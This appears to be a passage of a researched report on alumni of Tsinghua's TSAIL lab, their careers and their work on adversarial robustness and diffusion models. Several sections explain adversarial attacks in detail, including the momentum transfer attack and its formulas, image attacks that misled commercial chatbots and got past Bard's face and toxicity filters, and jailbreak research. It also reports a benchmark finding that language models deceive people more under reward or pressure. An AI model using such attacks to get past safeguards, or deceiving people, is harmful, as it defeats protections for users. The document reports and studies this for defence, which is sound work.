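# Researchers from Tsinghua's TSAIL group: where they went and what they took with them

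## Who trained at TSAIL, and where do they work now?

The Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning group (TSAIL) is a machine learning group in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Jun Zhu leads the group. He earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Tsinghua, completing his doctorate under Bo Zhang in 2009. He then spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, working with the machine learning researcher Eric Xing, and returned to Tsinghua in September 2011. He studies statistical machine learning, and much of his work uses Bayesian methods, which represent unknowns as probability distributions and update those distributions with new data.

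Former members of the group are best known for work on adversarial examples and diffusion models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a tiny change to every pixel in a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it a lorry. An attacker can compute such changes, sometimes without access to the model's inner workings.

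A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to produce new images, video or text by reversing a gradual corruption of data. For images, the corruption is random noise. Training adds more and more noise to real pictures, and the model learns to remove it a little at a time. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove the noise step by step to produce a new picture.

Neither subject appears on an old roster of the lab from Tsinghua University. The roster is undated but probably describes the lab in about 2015, since one postdoc on it earned his doctorate in 2014 and several undergraduates graduated in 2016. Bo Zhang was then director and Zhu co-director. The students' interests included topic modelling (the statistical discovery of themes in large collections of documents), crowdsourcing, time series and nonparametric Bayesian methods. Five people, including Chongxuan Li,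 listed deep learning, and an undergraduate, Kun Xu, listed generative models. For many others, including Jiaxin Shi and Yang Song, the entry contains only the placeholder word "interest", so the roster is an incomplete guide to what people were working on.

### Who counts as a member

The group's alumni page lists 41 former members (23 undergraduates, 11 doctoral students, six master's students and one postdoc), but Tianyu Pang, Yinpeng Dong, Chongxuan Li, Jiaxin Shi and Fan Bao, who helped make the group well known, are all missing. The page presumably covers some of the older laboratory around Bo Zhang, since it includes Xi Chen, who received a doctorate in 2007, two years before Zhu did. Its "now at" notes are also badly out of date. Although the page includes a 2024 master's graduate, members of the class of 2016 are still listed as doctoral students at Stanford.

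The people on these lists had different relationships with the lab. Doctoral students such as Pang, Li and Bao did their main training there under Zhu, in some cases with Bo Zhang as a second adviser. Postdocs already had doctorates when they arrived; Hang Su's was from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Undergraduates did research with the group during their first degree, which was not always in computer science, and then left. Of the 23 people on the alumni list, 22 are listed with a North American university. Dong and Su still work at Tsinghua, so they are not alumni in the usual sense.

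Li now runs his own group at Renmin University of China, also in Beijing. He counts among its alumni several doctoral students he supervised jointly with Zhu, including Bao, Cheng Lu, Kun Xu and Min Zhao. It is fair to list these students under both groups.

In the table below, a date in the last column is the date of the evidence, unless it follows "since", in which case it is when the job started.

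| Name | Tie to the group | Years | First known destination | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianyu Pang | Doctoral student | PhD 2022 | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | None known after Tencent, which he had reportedly left by November 2026 |
| Yinpeng Dong | Doctoral student; stayed at Tsinghua | PhD 2022; postdoc 2022–25 | Tsinghua, as postdoc | Assistant professor, College of AI, Tsinghua (since February 2025) |
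| Hang Su | Postdoc; stayed at Tsinghua | Postdoc by about 2015 | Tsinghua, as faculty | Associate professor of computer science, Tsinghua (undated) |
| Chongxuan Li | Doctoral student | Graduate student by about 2015 | Renmin University, by autumn 2021 | Associate professor, Renmin University (February 2025) |
| Jiaxin Shi | Doctoral student | Graduate student by about 2015 | Postdoc at Stanford and Microsoft Research (weak evidence) | Probably Meta Superintelligence Labs; out of Google DeepMind by February 2026 |
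| Fan Bao | Doctoral student | 2019–23 | Shengshu | Chief technology officer, Shengshu (February 2025) |
| Cheng Lu | Doctoral student | 2019–23 | OpenAI | Research scientist, OpenAI (February 2025) |
| Kun Xu | Undergraduate, then doctoral student | PhD 2016–21 | Citadel | Citadel (February 2025) |
| Min Zhao | Doctoral student | 2020–24 | Tsinghua, as postdoc | Postdoc, Tsinghua (February 2025) |
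| Xingxing Wei | Postdoc | Until 2019 | Beihang University | Associate professor, Beihang (undated) |
| Yang Song | Undergraduate | Until 2016 | Stanford, for a PhD | Research Principal, Meta Superintelligence Labs (December 2025) |
| Shengjia Zhao | Undergraduate | Until 2016 | Stanford, for a PhD | Chief Scientist, Meta Superintelligence Labs (December 2025) |
| Jiaming Song | Undergraduate | Until 2016 | Stanford, for a PhD | None confirmed after Stanford |
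| Zihao Xiao | Master's student | Until 2018 | RealAI | RealAI (undated) |
| Hengkai Tan | Doctoral student, not yet graduated | Current | Not applicable | Head of world models and embodied AI, Shengshu (undated) |

### Pang's nine months at Tencent

Pang studied mathematics and physics at Tsinghua, graduated in 2017 and finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2022. He then joined Sea AI Lab in Singapore, the research arm of the internet company Sea, as a senior research scientist. He co-wrote many of his papers from those years with Chao Du, another of Zhu's doctoral students, whom the alumni list still shows at Alibaba.

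Pang then moved to Tencent. According to KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan*, he was to start on 4 February 2026 as chief research scientist of Hunyuan, the company's family of large models. He would also lead its multimodal reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs to train models that handle images and video as well as text. The initial focus was on generative models. In June his team released UniRL, an open-source framework that provides a single pipeline for this kind of training, covering both diffusion models and autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time.

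Tencent then merged Hunyuan's language and multimodal departments on 24 July into one foundation model department under its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as Wu Yangyang and Li Ang reported in Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (2026). Their source expected Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI colleague of Yao's who had arrived that month, to run the multimodal side in practice.

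Pang was still a core author of UniRL when a new version came out in October. On 2 November, DoNews' short news item *消息称腾讯混元强化学习负责人庞天宇离职* reported that Pang, the head of reinforcement learning at Tencent's Hunyuan, had left. It cited unnamed insiders, by way of another Chinese outlet, and quoted neither Pang nor Tencent. The insiders thought he would most likely start a company.

Four days later a column on the same site, DoNews' *周畅庞天宇离职，多模态生成失宠了吗？* (2026), attributed the news to several sources and put Pang's stay at Tencent at less than nine months. It said he left because the merger, though it hadn't demoted him, had cost him the place in the organisation that Tencent first promised. The column argues that China's big technology companies are losing interest in multimodal generation, and Pang's exit suits that argument, so the motive deserves more caution than the dates. The departure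 itself seems reasonably well supported. Profiles that still list him at Tencent, or at Sea AI Lab, where he worked before that, are out of date.

### Shi, Li and Bao

Shi was a graduate student in the lab by about 2015 and led the development of ZhuSuan, an open-source library for probabilistic programming, during his doctorate. The only direct evidence of where he went next is Humantic AI's *Jiaxin Shi*, an automatically compiled profile that lists postdoctoral positions at Stanford and Microsoft Research. The profile is a weak source, but his papers are consistent with it. He wrote several around 2022 with Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research and one in 2023 with Emily Fox of Stanford.

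He later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on masked diffusion, a form of text diffusion in which the model restores words replaced by a mask symbol. Humantic AI still lists him there, but the announcement for his February 2026 seminar at the University of Texas at Austin, *Are Diffusion and Autoregression Truly Different?* (Shi, 2026), described him as a former DeepMind research scientist. He appears to have moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's central AI research organisation, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that he left DeepMind.

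Li stayed in Beijing. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences in 2014, then did his doctorate under Bo Zhang and Zhu, including a year in Max Welling's research group in Amsterdam. He has taught at Renmin University since at least autumn 2021 and is a tenure-track associate professor in its Gaoling School of AI. His group there built LLaDA, a series of diffusion language models. He continued to publish papers with Zhu into 2025.

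Bao began his doctorate in 2019, again with Zhu and Bo Zhang as advisers, and finished in 2023. By then he had led several papers on diffusion models. One of them, written with Li, Zhu and Zhang, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022. After his doctorate, he joined the start-up Shengshu as co-founder and chief technology officer.

His contemporaries scattered more widely. Lu, who co-authored some of the same work with Bao, joined OpenAI. Xu, the undergraduate with the early interest in generative models, stayed for a doctorate, worked with Pang on defences against adversarial examples, and then joined the financial firm Citadel.

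### The two who stayed

Dong has spent his whole career at Tsinghua. According to his Tsinghua faculty profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, he received his bachelor's degree there in 2017 and his doctorate under Zhu in 2022, then stayed in Zhu's department, computer science, as a postdoc for three years. In February 2025 he became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI, where he is also assistant to the dean. His listed subjects include the safety and alignment of large models, a continuation of the work on attacks and defences he began as a student.

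Su joined the lab as a postdoc. He earned all three of his degrees in electronic engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the last in 2014. He was not one of Zhu's students, though their many joint papers might suggest otherwise.

He is probably an associate professor now, though the computer science department has two profiles of him online that disagree. Tsinghua University's *Hang Su* lists him as an associate professor, while a second version of the page, with the same degrees and publications, lists him as an assistant professor. Neither profile is recent, since both lists of papers stop at 2019. ITU's *Hang Su*, a biography from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists him as an associate professor. It is probably more recent, because it credits him with more than 100 papers, against about 60 in the department's profiles. Tan, a doctoral student whom Su and Zhu advise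 jointly, also calls him an associate professor.

### Undergraduates and postdocs

The best-known people on the alumni list were at the lab only as undergraduates. Five of them graduated in 2016, and four of the five went to Stanford for their doctorates: Yang Song, Jiaming Song, Shengjia Zhao and Chengxu Zhuang.

By his own account, Yang Song invented many of the basic ideas of score-based diffusion models during his doctorate at Stanford, where Stefano Ermon was his adviser. The score is the gradient of the log probability density of the data, roughly the direction in which a noisy picture should change to look more like a real one. Song later led a team at OpenAI. By December 2025 he was Research Principal at Meta Superintelligence Labs, one of the largest American AI laboratories, where he led research with Zhao, the Chief Scientist and a former Tsinghua undergraduate from the same class.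 If Shi has joined them, Meta has at least three people who were once in Zhu's lab.

Song's documented connection to TSAIL is thin. He took his Tsinghua degree in mathematics and physics, and he names three people he worked with in those years: Zhu, Raquel Urtasun and Richard Zemel. Zhao's documented connection is thinner still. He is on the alumni list but not on the roster of about 2015, which includes both Songs among the undergraduates.

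Some of these ties outlasted graduation. In 2019 Shi wrote a paper on estimating scores with Song and Ermon. Pang worked with Ermon's group online for several months in 2020, and the same year he, Xu, Li and Zhu published a paper on the subject with Song and Ermon. Doctoral students who had stayed in Beijing thus continued the collaboration with Stanford for years after the class of 2016 left.

Other undergraduates on the list also chose academic paths, at least at first. Chi Jin went to Berkeley in 2013 and Jiaxuan You to Stanford in 2017. Shengyang Sun, who had worked on Bayesian methods in the lab, also left in 2017, for Toronto. The doctoral graduates on the list more often took jobs in industry, with two each at Alibaba and Microsoft Research Asia and one each at Bloomberg and IBM.

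Xingxing Wei is the only postdoc on the list. He left in 2019 and became an associate professor at Beihang University (BUAA).

### RealAI and Shengshu

Two companies grew out of the group, each working on one of its two best-known subjects. RealAI works on the security of AI systems. Zihao Xiao joined it after finishing his master's degree in 2018 and kept writing papers with his old colleagues. In 2020 he worked with Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu on a benchmark of how well image classifiers withstand attack.

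Shengshu, which makes the video generator Vidu, has closer links to the lab. Bao co-founded the company, and Zhu is the last-named author of the 2024 paper that introduced Vidu. Tan heads the company's work on world models, which predict how a scene will change, and on embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines. He is still a doctoral candidate at TSAIL.

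## What did they bring to research on robustness and AI safety?

Dong and Pang had just finished their bachelor's degrees when they entered a 2017 competition on adversarial examples at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The research team Google Brain ran the contest because the usual way of testing defences was unreliable. People who proposed a defence generally chose the attacks to test it against, so a good result might only mean the attacks were weak. In the competition, independent teams wrote the attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

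*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, describes a competition with three tracks. The first was for attacks that made a classifier give any wrong label, the second for attacks that forced a particular wrong label, and the third for defences. The attackers couldn't see or query the defences. They could change each colour value in an image, on a scale of 0 to 255, only up to a limit that ranged from 4 to 16 units depending on the batch. The tracks drew 91, 65 and 107 entries respectively in the final round.

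A six-person Tsinghua team that included Dong, Pang and Zhu won all three. Its defence labelled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly. Its general attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, barely ahead of the runner-up's 77.7%, and its targeted attack succeeded 40.2% of the time.

### The momentum attack

Entrants had no access to the defences, so they had to rely on transfer attacks. They made adversarial examples using their own models and hoped the same images would fool other models. This often works, because models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

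The simplest way to make such an image uses the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of its error. For each colour value in the image, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every value in that direction by the full permitted amount. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The resulting images almost always fool the model used to make them, but they transfer less well to other models than single-step images do, because the search tends to settle on quirks of the original model.

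Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reduced this problem with momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. Their attack keeps a running total, g, of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and J is the loss. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The step size α is the permitted change divided by the number of steps, so the image cannot leave the permitted range. The factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. At μ = 0 the method is the ordinary iterative attack, and at μ = 1, roughly the best setting in their tests, it adds up all the gradients so far.

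Suppose the normalised gradients for one colour value are +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1 in three successive steps. (In a real photograph they would be far smaller, since the absolute values of the gradients across the whole image add up to 1.) The ordinary attack uses only the sign of the latest gradient, so it raises the value, lowers it and raises it again, for a net change of one step. The momentum attack uses the sign of a running total, which with μ = 1 is 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.5. These are all positive, so it raises the value each time, for a net change of three steps.

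Steadier steps help an attack transfer because a direction that keeps increasing the loss is more likely to lead across a boundary that other models share. A direction that soon reverses may reflect a small irregularity in the model used for the attack. Dong and colleagues compared successive changes to the image and found that momentum made their direction more stable. They also suggested that steadier steps may help simply because they cancel out less, which makes the total change to the image larger, and both explanations could be true.

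They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with a limit of 16 units. Images made on one classifier, Inception v3, fooled its successor, Inception v4, 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the iterative attack and 28.2% for the one-step attack. Attacking several models at once, by averaging their outputs, worked better still. Images made on three other models fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time. Models trained to resist attacks were fooled less often, but the strongest version of the attack still fooled one of them 40.3% of the time.

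Other researchers soon built on the method. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined momentum with random resizing and padding of the image. The combined attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against leading defences and baselines from the competition, compared with 66.4% for the winning entry.

### The defence that won and then failed

The team's winning defence was a denoiser, a neural network that estimates the adversarial change to an image and subtracts it before classification. The team trained it to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original, rather than taking the more obvious approach of matching the pixels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the training data came from 14 kinds of attack, and the final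 entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

Despite its high average score, the defence labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against the most effective attack it faced, according to Kurakin and colleagues, while the entry in 24th place labelled 53.6% correctly in its own worst case.

The denoiser suited the contest's rules but did not solve the underlying problem. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (April 2018), Athalye and Carlini tested it against an attacker with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the system. An unmodified standard iterative attack reduced accuracy to 0% with a limit of only 4 units. The denoiser's designers had claimed white-box security only against an attacker who didn't know the denoiser was there. Athalye and Carlini argued that this security is of little use, since a serious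 attacker would consider the possibility of a defence.

### Adversarial training and how to measure it

The group then built its own benchmark. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attack methods against 16 models. They plotted how accuracy fell as the permitted change grew or the attacker took more steps, rather than reporting a single score. The curves showed that one defence could beat another at one limit and lose to it at a larger one, so a comparison at a single setting could mislead. The adversarially trained models were the most robust.

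Adversarial training means attacking a model while it trains. For each batch, the training program searches for small changes to the images that increase the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the model to label the changed images correctly. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still labels correctly under a specified attack. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

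*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for such tests. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, and Pang later reported his own results against it. The Tsinghua group also expanded its own benchmark. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced the new version, ARES-Bench, which also tests models' robustness to naturally occurring changes in images.

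Part of the field's apparent progress came from training settings that few people had examined. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared about 20 published methods and found that they differed even in basic settings. For example, weight decay, a penalty on large values inside the model, ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005. A slightly different value could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, enough to hide a new method's benefit or make it appear to have one. When they retrained an older method, TRADES, with better settings, it set a new record. They tested only on CIFAR-10 and warned that their findings might not always hold on other data.

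### Diffusion models as a defence

At Sea AI Lab, Pang worked on raising robust accuracy. Adversarial training benefits from a lot of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Other researchers had added images generated by an early diffusion model. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used images from a newer model instead and left the training almost unchanged.

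Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images. The previous best without outside data was 66.11%, from a model trained with 100 million generated images, so image quality seems to matter as well as quantity. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 88.74% to 93.25%.

Others have since passed that figure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reached 73.71% with larger models and more generated data. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) then raised it to 75.28% by adjusting the finished model's internal signals.

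Dong, Su and Zhu used a diffusion model in a different way, as the classifier itself. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to a picture and make the diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label. The label with the smallest prediction error wins. If the picture shows a dog, the label "dog" should help the model more than "lorry" does. Assuming that every label is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem turns the errors into probabilities:

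p(y | x) ∝ exp(−average noise-prediction error for label y)

Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion model would reach 100% robust accuracy, but their real one reached 35.94%. They therefore added a preliminary step that nudges the picture, by up to 8 units per colour value, towards images to which the model assigns a higher probability, which raised robust accuracy to 75.67%. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The second attack also changes colour values but limits the total change to the picture, and the last one shifts parts of the picture slightly.

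| Defence | No attack | Up to 8 units per value | Limited total change | Shifted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, from Wang and colleagues | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Diffusion classifier with preliminary step | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

The most striking difference is in the last column. Adversarial training prepared Wang and colleagues' model for changes of up to 8 units per value, but gave it almost no protection against shifts. The diffusion classifier needed no training on any particular attack. But the shifting attack did not lower the plain classifier's accuracy at all, which could mean that it is very robust or that the attack works badly on this kind of model.

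The method also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary diffusion model would have to run for every label at every noise level. Chen and colleagues redesigned the network to handle all labels in one pass, but it still has to run once per noise level, whereas an ordinary classifier runs only once. Because thorough attacks take so much computation, they tested only 512 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The 4.77-point lead over Wang and colleagues' model is therefore less certain than it looks.

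The attacks also call for caution, partly because Chen and colleagues ran them themselves. They could compute exact gradients only for a version with one nudging step, because the full version, with five, needed too much memory. On the one-step version, attacks using exact gradients reduced accuracy to 69.53%, and attacks using an approximation reduced it to 69.92%. This supports using the approximation for the full version but doesn't prove that it was adequate. No outside team appears to have published an attack that breaks the classifier, but that is weak evidence when testing takes so much computation. The same paper shows that robustness estimates for such defences can be too high. It reports a stronger attack on DiffPure, an earlier system that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification, which cut DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%.

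### From classifiers to chatbots

By 2023, several chatbots could accept images, and transfer attacks worked on them too. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) altered images so that openly available models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 described something the attacker had chosen.

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues tested commercial AI products on 200 images, which they had altered using substitute models whose internals they could see. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, described 22% of the images wrongly, compared with 26% for Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86% for Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The team also got past Bard's filters for blocking pictures of faces and toxic images.

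Dong's later work covers many other kinds of failure. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy of 21 models that handle both text and images, using 32 tasks. It found that even an irrelevant image could make a model more likely to reveal private information or show bias, so safety measures that work for text alone may be less reliable once a model accepts images.

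Dong, Pang and colleagues have also studied jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to ignore its safety training. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models more resistant by teaching them to reason about the risks of a request before answering. The system generates many possible lines of reasoning, searches them for steps that are both safe and helpful, and trains the model to favour those steps. With extra searching while answering, the trained models were about as safe under attack as Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

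According to Tsinghua University's profile of Dong, this method was "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1", a Chinese reasoning model. This probably refers to RealSafe-R1, a version of DeepSeek's openly available model with additional safety training, which Dong and his colleagues published in 2025. It could also mean that DeepSeek itself used the method.

DeceptionBench, also from 2025, tests whether language models deceive people in realistic situations. Huang, Sun and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios in five areas, including healthcare and education, and turned them into more than 1,000 test items. Models deceived more in versions that offered them a reward or put them under pressure. Dong is a co-author, and the last author is Xingxing Wei, the former TSAIL postdoc now at Beihang.

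### What OpenAI used

According to the profile, the momentum method also produced the first successful attacks on commercial multimodal models, and OpenAI used the work to evaluate the robustness of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI did use something from Dong's group, but less than the profile suggests.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, studied whether OpenAI's models resist attacks better when they reason more before answering. Most of the experiments used text. For one of the image experiments, the OpenAI team gave Attack-Bard, the set of altered images from the Bard study, to a version of o1 that accepts images. The prompt included information about the possible labels, and the model had to identify what each picture showed. Accuracy generally improved with more reasoning but stayed between roughly 54% and 60%,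 compared with about 88% to 93% on the unaltered versions.

OpenAI therefore used a ready-made set of images from Dong's group. The study does not describe running the momentum method against o1, and nobody had adapted the images to that model. An attack designed for o1 might have been more effective. The experiment was part of research into reasoning time, not a general safety evaluation of o1.

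Other researchers have since used the same images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improved other models' accuracy on Attack-Bard, and argues that this should mainly help models that training has already made somewhat robust. According to its abstract, the gains that OpenAI found fade when attackers can use gradients or images.

### Do tiny changes matter for real misuse?

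Much of this work concerns changes too small for a person to notice, which may have little to do with misuse. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can rephrase the request instead of altering pixels. Adversarial training also requires developers to specify in advance which changes an attacker might make, and nobody can list every way of wording a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of adversarial machine learning that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

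Defenders of the research point out that the user may be the victim, and the attacker a stranger who has planted something in a web page or an image. Kurakin and colleagues argued in 2018 that similar flaws could one day let attackers take control of powerful AI systems. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a post about the o1 study, OpenAI called the problem more urgent now that models browse the web and take actions for their users. Tests with small changes also have clear right answers, since a wrong label for a photograph is easy to recognise. In OpenAI's study, by contrast, human evaluators often disagreed about whether an answer to a misuse request was harmful.

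The objection is strongest against the CIFAR-10 scores, because a few more points of robust accuracy on tiny images are poor evidence of how a chatbot will handle a dangerous request. It is weaker against the transfer attacks, which misled commercial chatbots and got past Bard's image filters without access to the models' internals.

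## What did they bring to image and video generation?

The diffusion classifier in the robustness work chose the label with the smallest noise-prediction error. Ordinary diffusion models learn by reducing the same kind of error. The training program takes a real picture, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = √(1 − wₜ) x₀ + √wₜ ε

Here wₜ is the share of noise at step t, which rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number, then guesses the noise. Training minimises the average of

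‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's guess. A network that guesses well has also learned the score at each noise level, because the two differ only by a known factor:

∇ log q(xₜ) ≈ −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √wₜ

Here q is the probability density of pictures with that much noise. Suppose one colour value is 0.5, the share of noise is 0.36 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the score is −1/0.6, or about −1.7. The minus sign means that a lower value would be more probable, as expected, because the noise raised the value.

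### Estimating scores with Stanford

In 2005, long before diffusion models became popular, Aapo Hyvärinen proposed score matching, which fits a model by making its score match that of the data. The data's score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective. The resulting objective includes a sum of second derivatives, one for each number in the image (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and each takes another pass through the network.

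Song, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Score Matching*, avoided most of this work by comparing the scores only along a random direction, v. For a model with score s, their method minimises the average of

vᵀ∇s(x)v + ½(vᵀs(x))²

With one random direction, this takes two gradient computations, compared with 3,073 for the full sum on a CIFAR-10 image. One direction per image was often enough. Yang Song and Sahaj Garg of Stanford shared first authorship, and Shi was the only author at Tsinghua.

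A year later, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Learning of Generative Models via Finite-Difference Score Matching*, replaced the remaining derivatives with differences between nearby values. For example, they estimated the second derivative along v from three values of the model's log density:

log p(x + v) + log p(x − v) − 2 log p(x)

A computer can evaluate all three at once, but it has to compute nested derivatives one after another. The change made sliced score matching more than 2.5 times faster and denoising score matching, a related method, more than 1.5 times faster. The resulting models were about as good. Yang Song and Ermon were again co-authors.

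Modern diffusion models instead train with a noise-prediction objective, a form of the denoising score matching that Pascal Vincent introduced in 2011. Neither shortcut is necessary when a network outputs the score directly.

The two Songs made their main contributions to diffusion at Stanford, without co-authors from Tsinghua. In 2019 Yang Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate scores at several noise levels, then generated pictures by following those estimates from heavy noise to light. The next year Yang Song and several co-authors described adding noise as a continuous process, which brought score-based models and noise-predicting models into one framework. Also in 2020, Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Ermon developed denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM). DDIM removes the randomness from the reverse steps and lets an already trained model skip most of them.

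### Analytic-DPM

Bao's early work also aimed to speed up diffusion models, which often needed 1,000 steps or more to produce a picture. In each step, the program samples a slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve. The network is trained to predict the curve's centre but usually not its width, so researchers generally set the width, or variance, by hand.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic-DPM*, proved that the best variance follows from the score. For the standard way of adding noise, their result simplifies to

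σₜ² = βₜ / (1 − βₜ) × (1 − βₜ E‖∇ log q(xₜ)‖² / d)

where βₜ is the variance of the noise added in that one step, d is the number of values in the picture and E is an average over noisy pictures. The term after the last minus sign is the share of the step's noise that the noisy picture reveals. If βₜ is 0.02 and the picture reveals nothing about the noise, the best variance is about 0.0204. If it reveals a quarter of the noise, the best variance falls to about 0.0153. The more the network can work out, the less randomness the reverse step needs.

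The method requires no further training. It runs a trained model on noisy pictures, averages the squared size of the score at each noise level and puts the results into the formula. As few as 10 or 100 samples were enough. Because the network's score is only approximate, the method then limits the estimates to a range that the theory guarantees. It also searches for the best steps to keep.

Analytic-DPM used at most 50 steps to produce pictures of about the same quality as the full process. This made it 20 to 80 times faster than running every step, though DDIM could already skip steps. Later in 2022 Cheng Lu, Bao, Li, Zhu and two others published DPM-Solver, which needed around 10 steps.

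Credit for Analytic-DPM, the paper that won the ICLR award, extends beyond one lab because Bao did the work during an internship at Huawei and Li was by then at Renmin University.

### U-ViT and UniDiffuser

Bao then turned to the network itself. Most image diffusion models used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages, enlarges it again and passes fine detail directly from the early layers to the late ones. Language models used transformers, which process a sequence of items called tokens and let each token use information from all the others. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into small square patches and treats them as tokens.

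In *All are Worth Words*, Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022) combined the two designs in a network called U-ViT. It treats each noisy patch, the step number, and the condition, such as a class label or a written description, as tokens. It also borrows the U-Net's long skip connections, which join the output of an early layer to that of a matching late layer. A learned linear transformation merges the two outputs before the next layer. The skip connections carry fine detail, which the network needs to predict the noise in every pixel.

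The team tested these choices separately on CIFAR-10. Long skip connections helped, but only with a learned transformation. Adding the early output directly to the late one didn't help, since the connections inside a transformer already do something similar. Giving the network the step number as a token worked better than using it to rescale the values inside each layer.

Researchers usually compare such models by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, U-ViT scored 2.29, while the best U-Net diffusion model in the comparison scored 3.60. The team concluded that U-ViT was at least comparable to a U-Net of similar size, but this overstates its performance at 64 × 64 pixels, where it scored 4.26 and a U-Net of about the same size scored 2.07. The larger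 patches in that version may partly explain the gap, because small patches worked better in the team's other tests.

The next project, UniDiffuser, used a transformer for both pictures and text. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*. UniDiffuser gives each type of data its own noise level. The network receives a noisy picture, a noisy text representation and both noise levels, and predicts the noise in the picture and in the text representation.

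The user can then choose the task by setting the noise levels. If the text is kept free of noise, the model removes noise from the picture to turn a description into an image. If the picture is kept clean, the model denoises the text to produce a caption. Text left as pure noise carries no information, so the model generates a picture without a prompt. Reducing both levels together produces a matching picture and text. Earlier systems typically needed a separate model for each task, but this model learns all of them in a single training run.

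U-ViT had seven authors, all of whom also worked on UniDiffuser: Bao, Shen Nie, Kaiwen Xue, Yue Cao, Li, Su and Zhu. On the U-ViT paper, Bao, Su and Zhu gave Tsinghua as their affiliation, while Nie, Xue and Li gave Renmin. Cao was at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Li and Nie later worked together on diffusion for text.

### Vidu

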